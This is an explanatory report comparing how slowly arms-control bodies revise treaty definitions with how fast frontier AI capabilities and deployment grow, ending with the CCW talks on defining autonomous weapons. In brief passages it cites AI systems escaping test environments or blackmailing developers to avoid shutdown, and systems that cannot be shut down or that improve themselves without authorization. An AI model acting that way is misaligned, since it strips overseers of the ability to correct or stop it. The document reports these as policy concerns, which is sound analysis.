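# How Fast Arms Control Bodies Change Definitions, Compared with the Pace of AI Progress

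## How treaties define what they ban, and who can change the definition later

Before the First World War, the European powers banned poison gas only when it was released by projectiles. In April 1915, at the Second Battle of Ypres, Germany released chlorine from canisters instead, so its first large-scale gas attack was technically allowed, as Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*.

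An arms control treaty has to define what it bans, and its negotiators can only define technology they know or can guess at. How long do states take to agree on a definition, or to change it after the technology changes? Would that be fast enough for artificial intelligence (AI), where governments have begun to discuss international prohibitions?

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control roughly as any agreement between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons. Some treaties, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, try to keep the underlying technology from spreading. Others restrict only the weapon itself. They may ban it, as treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions do; cap the number each side may own, as New START did for American and Russian nuclear weapons; or limit how armies may use it.

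Clear wording does not ensure compliance. Later in the same war, armies fired gas shells, which the ban plainly covered. Across the history that Lamberth and Scharre review, the legal status of an agreement seems to have mattered less than the fear that the other side would retaliate in kind. But two rivals can hold each other to a limit only if both know where it lies, so they still need a clear definition.

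### What a definition can hold on to

The pre-war gas ban applied to a means of delivery, while other rules of the period applied to the circumstances in which a weapon was used. The 1907 Hague Convention prohibited bombarding "undefended" cities from the air, but its drafters did not foresee how weak air defences would be against bombers. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew on board before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply at first, but found that this left its submarines vulnerable to even lightly armed merchant ships. These problems arose because the drafters guessed wrong about how the weapon would work, not because anyone misread an ambiguous word.

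The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers avoids that kind of guess because it sets no limit on a laser's power. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so it also covers new types of laser designed for that purpose. Lamberth and Scharre judge the ban successful to date, but it is only one case, and they also find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Defining a weapon by its purpose also makes compliance harder to verify, because an inspector can measure a laser's output but not its designer's intention.

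A total ban is the simplest to define, and total bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. American and Soviet negotiators made very complicated rules work, but they needed only two signatures and were limiting what each side built in peacetime. A total ban on AI is hardly an option. It would lack the clarity of "no gas" because people disagree about what counts as AI, and Lamberth and Scharre compare it to nineteenth-century states declaring "no industrialization". An agreement on AI would have to name particular uses or behaviours and define each one.

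### Four ways to change a definition

A treaty legally binds its parties from the date it enters into force. After that, somebody has to deal with the cases the drafters missed. Many treaties set up a commission, council or conference to do this and other work. In these treaty bodies, the states parties (the states bound by the treaty) meet to carry out the treaty. Some treaty bodies have inspectors and a permanent staff, while others are just two delegations that meet a few times a year. Their powers over definitions differ considerably, but a definition can change in four ways.

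An amendment changes the text of the treaty. A state proposes new wording, a conference adopts it, and then each government has to ratify it, often with its parliament's approval. The new text usually binds only the states that accept it, so two versions of one treaty can be in force for years. In December 2001, for example, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the parent treaty of the laser protocol, agreed to extend it to civil wars. The change took effect in May 2004, and only for the states that had accepted it.

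Many treaties list substances, equipment or thresholds in annexes, and some let the parties make technical changes to an annex through a shorter procedure that does not require ratification. Typically, a proposal is sent to all parties and takes effect after a fixed period if nobody objects. But the parties must first accept that the change is technical, and a state that would lose from it has a strong incentive to call it political.

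In an agreed interpretation, the parties state what a term in the treaty means without changing the text. They can do this in a single meeting if they all agree, and the law of treaty interpretation gives such statements weight. But they can't easily give a word a meaning it plainly doesn't have, because a government or parliament will eventually object that this amends the treaty without ratification.

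Finally, the meaning of a term can change through practice, when states act as if the term covers something, or as if it does not, and no other state objects. The best-known example comes from outside arms control. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for most Security Council decisions, but the Council has long let decisions pass when a permanent member abstains, and this did not require amending the Charter. Long-standing practice can even become customary law, which binds states without a treaty. But nobody formally proposes such a change or adopts it on a set date, so it is usually clear only in hindsight that the meaning has shifted. Until then, a single determined objection may be enough to reopen the matter.

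### Consensus

Many arms control bodies decide by consensus, which means a decision is adopted if no state formally objects. This is a little weaker than unanimity, because a state can stay silent or absent without blocking the decision, but any state can still veto it by objecting. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes an example from the expert talks on autonomous weapons. In 2025, most states wanted to drop the word "lethal", but a few, including China, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping it. Because the group must work by consensus, it had to look for extra wording that both camps could accept.

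The rule protects states from being bound by limits they refused. This matters because a ban on a weapon achieves little if the states that own the weapon leave. But the rule also lets the most reluctant state decide how fast definitions change. That state may not need to use its veto, since the others will usually weaken a text in advance to avoid one.

The veto also favors governments that want a narrower ban, because it preserves the existing text. If the technology changes, the same wording covers less and less of what states build, so these governments can narrow the ban by waiting and objecting to any change in the text.

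States that lose patience with consensus rules can turn to other forums. The UN General Assembly does not need consensus, but its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. States that wanted bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) negotiated them outside the UN.

### Five dates for one change

The time states took to close the gap in the gas ban can be six weeks or sixty years, depending on which two of five dates one compares. These are the dates when the problem becomes known, a state submits a proposal, the body decides, the decision takes legal effect, and states apply it. The gas case is an imperfect illustration because states closed the gap with a new treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, rather than by revising the old one, but all five dates are easy to find.

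| Date | Poison gas | Time since the problem became known |
|---|---|---|
| The problem becomes known | April 1915: chlorine from canisters at Ypres | – |
| A state tables a proposal | May 1925: a conference on the arms trade opens in Geneva and takes up gas | 10 years |
| The body decides | June 1925: the conference adopts the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of gas in war by any means | 10 years |
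| The decision takes legal effect | February 1928: the Protocol enters into force | almost 13 years |
| States apply it | From 1928 for the first parties; the United States ratifies in 1975 | 13 to 60 years |

Even these entries are debatable. The Washington treaty of 1922 already included a ban on gas, but it never entered into force because France did not ratify it. If that treaty counts as the first proposal, negotiation took more than three years instead of six weeks. The date of application is even less certain. Lamberth and Scharre report that Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared, before ratifying the Protocol, that it would cease to be binding if any one country failed to comply.

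The time from problem to proposal depends mostly on attention and political will. The time from proposal to decision shows how fast diplomats can agree. Ratification and waiting periods follow, and then states have to change their laws, licences and military manuals. Defenders of a treaty body tend to quote the time from proposal to decision, which is often the shortest interval and is the one the body controls. For a comparison with AI, the whole period matters, from when the problem becomes known to when states apply the decision, because the technology keeps changing throughout.

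The method can also make the bodies look faster than they are. Only completed changes have all five dates, so an average over them leaves out failed proposals and talks that are still going on. An unfinished case should count as taking at least as long as it has lasted.

### Where AI red lines stand in December 2026

An AI red line is an AI behaviour or use that states agree must never happen. Much of the term's current use comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal that two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its suggested red lines include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that nobody can shut down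 immediately if humans lose control of them.

The campaign endorses no particular list and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. One example would prohibit AI systems capable of "significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorization, and someone would have to decide how much improvement is significant. Another concerns AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them, so the threshold would shift as defenders' patching speed changed.

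The appeal calls for governments to reach an agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its accompanying questions and answers describe a more modest goal for that date, when a General Assembly resolution could invite negotiations or a group of willing states could launch them. In terms of the five dates, the first is a decision and the second is little more than a proposal. With under four weeks left, there is no sign of the decision.

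Officials have since adopted this language. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to unite around "agreed red lines", with independent verification (UNOG, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk's Global Update*). Raja (2026), in *UN*, a dispatch for the Third World Network, quotes him as saying that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. This comes close to a definition and is based on observable behaviour, but a treaty would need a much more precise test.

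Two weeks later the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new international body, nearer to a treaty body, that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China are the two countries that matter most for frontier AI.

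At one meeting in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They have been slower to agree on its limits. After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were required but gave no details, and the Chinese account included only one line on AI, that it should stay "always under human control"; Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, was unimpressed.

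The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, but his wording varied. In the interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Many uses of a drone fall under the first phrase but not the second, and definitions are meant to close that kind of gap. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

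At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for something broader. He urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, under independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that states could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also set a standard for any such arrangement, that "our ability to govern the technology evolves just as quickly as the technology itself", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to the one-year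 deadline.

No binding global agreement sets red lines for AI. Older treaties still apply when someone uses AI to break them, so a chemical weapon designed with a model's help is still illegal, but none of them prohibits an AI behaviour as such. The nearest thing to an AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024. States that ratify it must keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but each state judges whether any use calls for a ban. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain uses outright, but only within the Union. All 193 UNESCO member states support its 2021 recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, which is not binding. The 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese leaders that humans must control nuclear weapons is a political statement and is not binding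 either.

There is no treaty body for AI red lines yet, and no definition to revise. A first agreement would need both definitions and a procedure for changing them, and negotiators would probably settle these by consensus.

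## How fast frontier AI capabilities and deployment change

Whoever drafts a first agreement on AI will have that year's systems in mind. How soon its wording goes out of date depends on how fast those systems change, which has no natural unit. The most widely used measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a person needs to do it, so its results are in hours.

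### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, nearly all computing work. The easiest take a person seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

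The team timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and the team defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. The team estimated the length of tasks that had no usable timings. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times, and the team counted each attempt as a success or a failure.

Models do well on short tasks and badly on long ones. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

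$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $\beta$ sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$, the model's time horizon, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, had one of 110 minutes.

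Kwa and colleagues also used the same curves to estimate horizons at 80% success instead of 50%. These horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost exactly the same rate, so the choice of threshold has little effect on the measured speed of progress.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a person would take to do the task, not how long the AI works on its own. The AI usually finishes several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the person in the comparison is a newcomer, closer to a freelancer than to an employee who knows the project. In one check, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. By that ratio, a two-hour task could take someone who knows the code about 7 to 24 minutes.

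The horizon also varies with the kind of work. In a note for METR on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### Estimates of the doubling time

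The horizons in the March 2025 paper lay close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release dates, which means they grew exponentially at a steady rate. They doubled about every 207 days, or seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. But o3 lay clearly above the line, which was already a sign of faster growth.

In January 2026 METR revised its task suite, increasing the total to 228 tasks and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives the doubling times before and after the revision, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

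| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The usual summary, that the doubling time fell from seven months to about four, compares the top row with the middle one. That comparison is fair, but it combines two effects. Progress sped up after 2023 on both the old and new tasks. The revised task set also made it look about another 20% faster, because it lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

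*METR Time Horizons* (2026), an online commentary on the revision, estimates the current pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. This falls between METR's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. The commentary attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Spending on this cannot keep rising so steeply once it makes up a sizable share of the computing budget, so the commentary forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

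Some of the growth in time horizons since 2023 may have required relatively little improvement in the models. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. In 2023, GPT-4 was near the start of the 2-to-30-minute range.

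But the leading models had passed the easy stretch by early 2025, and their progress did not slow afterwards. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), doubling every 3.7 months. This rate is based on only two models, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth either.

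The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In a note for METR, Alexander Barry (2026) estimated that the best models' 50% horizons might need to be reduced by about 30% to correct for noise in the human times, though he could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Such errors largely cancel out when one horizon is divided by another to measure growth. An error that increases with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced one by giving its harder tasks to stronger people,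 which nobody outside METR can test.

Measurement is weakest for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and there were few tasks left that the best models failed. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she decided her forecast was much too conservative. However, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) also notes that the 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a tenfold gain per year, that range spans about 13 months of progress. By May METR was warning on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

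METR responded in November 2026 with a new set of measurements, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR has therefore overhauled its test twice in 20 months. A treaty that based a threshold on such a test would need someone to overhaul it in the same way.

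### Has progress sped up?

Time horizons are one measure from one organisation. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) reports a broader test, covering four measures: METR's time horizons, Epoch's own index combining many benchmarks, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted later results. The curves ranged from a steady trend to one that rises to infinity at a finite date.

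Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines fitted best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On a logarithmic plot of time horizons, a straight line means a constant doubling time, so this result suggests that the doubling time fell once, in 2024, rather than shrinking continuously. But several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. In a separate calculation, Epoch dated the change to April 2024 on its own index, which has grown almost twice as fast since, and to October 2024 on METR's time horizons, where growth accelerated by 40%.

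WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for those conditions. Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the exception is consistent with the three measures that did speed up, which rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answer.

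METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of whether AI now speeds up its own development. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal benchmark results, training data and interviews. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, a period that already included most of the acceleration that Epoch found.

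EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on its version of the Epoch index sped up 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were 1.3 or 3. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but it had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. Some of them guessed in internal polls that the speed-up was as high as 12-fold, but METR gave these quick answers little weight. METR also warned that its estimate could be too high if Anthropic had tuned its models to the benchmarks, or because the company's earlier progress had been comparatively slow.

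Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations anyway.

The assessment is relevant to the red line against self-improving AI in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. An inspector applying that rule would need to know how much of a company's progress came from its AI. METR spent eleven weeks inside a company that had agreed to the inspection, and it could not say with confidence whether progress had sped up by a third or tripled.

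In October, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile. The company may mean different things by progress, or the situation may have changed within weeks, but neither statement gives outsiders a growth rate.

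### Evidence for slower progress

The case for slower progress rests mostly on work that a computer cannot grade. In one of METR's new tasks in November, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, citing an article in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in software, a program that passes its tests is often not good enough. METR's *Notes* (2026) includes a March finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark.

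These results show that the models are weaker at such work, but not how fast they are improving at it. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That is progress, but a doubling time can't be calculated from two verbal grades. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

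*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes the benchmark trend using data from inside the companies. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their AI completes real research tasks that employees give it. Naam used the same models' scores on the Epoch index to estimate their METR-style horizons, then compared these estimates with the horizons in the internal data. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models as of 1 September, he extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours, while the corresponding internal figures were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

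There are decent objections to this, and Naam answers several in an addendum. The Epoch index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, and Anthropic, which has released much less data, may be well ahead of both companies. Some of the tasks that employees hand over may also be impossible. This matters a lot at an 80% success rate, because even a perfect model would barely reach it if a fifth of the tasks had no solution. The estimated horizons are also extrapolations, so part of the gap could be extrapolation error.

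For a treaty, the size of the gap between benchmark results and practical work matters less than whether it is growing. If practical work trailed the benchmark but improved at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, or a lag of a year and a half at the fast pace and three years at the slow one. Definitions would then start to go out of date later, but would do so just as quickly. Naam's more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. That covers four months at one company, which is too short a period to estimate a rate with any confidence.

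OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), also reports progress. Its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and at 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The doubling in success rate over seven months can't be converted into a growth rate for the time horizon without knowing how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Progress on everyday research work is probably slower than on the benchmark, but how much slower is unknown.

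### Deployment

A definition can also fall behind when a system spreads, even if the system does not improve. A rule written for a few companies works differently when anyone can run the same model.

The number of weekly ChatGPT users has grown at roughly the slower of METR's two rates. OpenAI said it had 100 million in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, which is a doubling about every eight months. This growth cannot continue for long, because little more than three further doublings would reach the world's population.

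Revenue is a better indicator of how intensively people and companies use the models. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Those rates imply doubling times of about seven, five and four months. The acceleration is partly due to Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rises even if neither company speeds up. Todd considers the crucial question to be whether Anthropic can keep up its pace at that size.

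New models also displace old ones quickly. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's horizon, and in mid-2026 its page listed three recent models, including GPT-5.5, without a figure. A treaty body that waited for an agreed measurement of the best model would often get it after a newer model had taken the lead.

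The spread of capabilities to open-weight models may matter most for enforcement. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough computing power can then run or modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model, released in April 2026, was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The company's estimate concerns general performance, so the lag for a particular dangerous ability could be longer or shorter. If it is roughly right, states that agree on a limit for the most advanced models have three to six months before people outside the agreement can download something comparable. Over time, more developers can also train such models themselves, because the computation needed to reach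 the same result keeps falling.

### Converting a delay into growth

With a doubling time, one can restate any procedural delay as an amount of technical change. If a delay lasts $D$ months and the time horizon doubles every $T$ months, the horizon grows during the delay by a factor of

$$2^{D/T}$$

because $D/T$ is the number of doublings that fit into the delay. The table uses the tenfold-a-year pace ($T$ = 3.6 months) and the long-run pace since 2019 ($T$ = 7 months).

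| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 14 months | 15-fold | 4-fold |
| 27 months | 180-fold | 14-fold |
| 46 months | 7,000-fold | 95-fold |

For example, the extension of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to civil wars took effect 29 months after the parties agreed to it. In that time, growth would be about 270-fold at the fast pace and 18-fold at the slow one. The 29 months do not include the time the states had already spent negotiating.

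The choice of doubling time hardly matters for a delay of one month, but after 46 months the two columns differ by a factor of more than 70. The effect of statistical error also grows with the delay. METR's interval for models since 2023, 107 to 161 days, corresponds to growth of anywhere between 34-fold and 205-fold over 27 months. For delays of more than about a year, the table is a better guide to the order of magnitude of growth than to the exact amount.

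It also assumes that the trend continues, which is uncertain. If reinforcement learning has given a temporary boost, the fast column is too high. If AI is now speeding up its own development, as METR thinks is probably happening at Anthropic, even that column could be too low. The longest delays imply time horizons that METR cannot test. Growth of 7,000-fold from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would give a horizon of 84,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work, and METR has no way to time a person on a task that long.

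A horizon that is 180 times longer does not make a model 180 times more capable either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps, whereas each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian describe between 2 and 30 minutes is an example.

The table is even less a measure of danger. A ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons means much the same whether the system's time horizon is an hour or a year. A limit on AI that finds software flaws faster than defenders can patch them is far more exposed to growth in the horizon, because the ability it describes is close to what METR tests. Even there, the harm may depend on a threshold, and a model just short of it could cross it during a one-month delay in which its horizon grew by only a fifth.

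## Defining autonomous weapons before a treaty exists

Since 2014 governments have been trying to describe a weapon that can choose and attack a target without an operator's intervention. Campaigners call such weapons killer robots, and diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The forum where these governments meet is the only arms control forum that has tried to define an AI-related weapon. Its members took up the definition before they had agreed to write any rules, so their work is a fair test of what happens when the definition comes first.

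### The forum

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. States adopted it in 1980 as a framework for protocols that each deal with one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The newest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A new protocol would need consensus.

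The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. In 2016 they created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. In May 2023 fourteen parties, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a draft protocol. The same year, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

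In November 2023 the parties agreed to a more cautious mandate, giving the group until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, then introduced a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as delegations commented on it. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens by warning that no part has reached consensus until the whole text has, so any party could still reopen any sentence.

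### How the description changed

The basic wording of the most common definition is older than the talks. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces it to a definition that the US Department of Defense issued in 2012. The department's current version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...".

The group called its wording a "working characterization", never a definition. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces the wording from version to version up to June 2026. The table gives the main steps, with the text the group finally adopted.

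| Date | What the system does | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "identification, selection or engagement of a target" | – |
| 28 August 2024 | "identify, select and engage a target" | Also covers systems that only support these tasks |
| 8 November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage a target" | Supporting systems drop out |
| 12 May 2025 | "select and engage a target" | "Identify" drops out |
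| 18 December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage a target" | A system still counts if a person sets the target's parameters |
| 5 June 2026 | The same three functions | A system does not count if people determine the specific target or group of targets |
| 4 September 2026 | "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | Adds "in a way that results in loss of life" |

Much of the argument was over small words, such as whether "and" or "or" should join the three functions in the definition. A weapon that performs only one of them by itself may count as autonomous under "or", but not under "and", which requires all three and so covers fewer weapons. In early 2025, the delegations that wanted "and" cited the group's 2019 report in support, but Sari notes that the sentence they cited uses "or".

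The verb "identify" was removed from the text and later restored for a similar reason. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted it included because without it the description might cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that a separate requirement would narrow the group's work too much. The chair sided with them and dropped the word in May 2025. It was restored by September at the suggestion of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which between 2015 and 2018 had itself treated identification as part of selection.

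Sari thinks both camps focused on the wrong thing, because even a genuinely autonomous weapon shares these functions with people, and what matters is how they divide the work. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its operators choose the area and load a library of hostile radar signals. The Harpy then searches, compares what it detects with the library and attacks a match without further approval. It therefore selects the individual radar from a category that people chose.

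The final text's description of autonomous weapons depends roughly on whether personnel or the system selects the specific target. According to a machine transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explained shortly before the adoption that a weapon falls outside the description if personnel have themselves determined the target, such as a particular enemy formation, but within it if they specify only a class of targets and the system selects from that class.

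### What the states still dispute

The ICRC proposed the extra wording meant to settle the dispute over "lethal", and the United States and Israel initially supported it. The December draft kept the word in the name but did not exclude a weapon merely because someone could use it without killing anyone. The September text then put "loss of life" into the main sentence. This seems a step back, though less of one given the chair's explanation. He told the delegations that the test is whether a system is capable of killing, and that the group had considered and not adopted wording based on its purpose or primary function. The protocol on blinding lasers, by contrast, covers weapons according to their purpose.

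A test of capability is harder to evade than one of purpose, but it also covers more. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari examines another late change. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon system to be "functionally integrated". A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. Under the final text, the parts need only be "operating together". The chair said that the new wording meant the same and avoided terms that delegations understood differently, but Sari doubts that the meaning is unchanged. In a network where any of several sensors may supply the target, the parts that make up the weapon can change from one attack to the next, and states might have to review ordinary sensors as if they were weapons.

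States disagree most about the degree of human control. In 2025 most of them accepted the chair's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the amount of control vary with the situation, but they disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that the existing law of armed conflict already requires such control, while the United States regarded it as useful guidance on how to comply with that law. India and Israel had reservations about the phrase and asked whether it would apply during design and deployment as well as use. Turkey accepted the final report on the understanding that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control.

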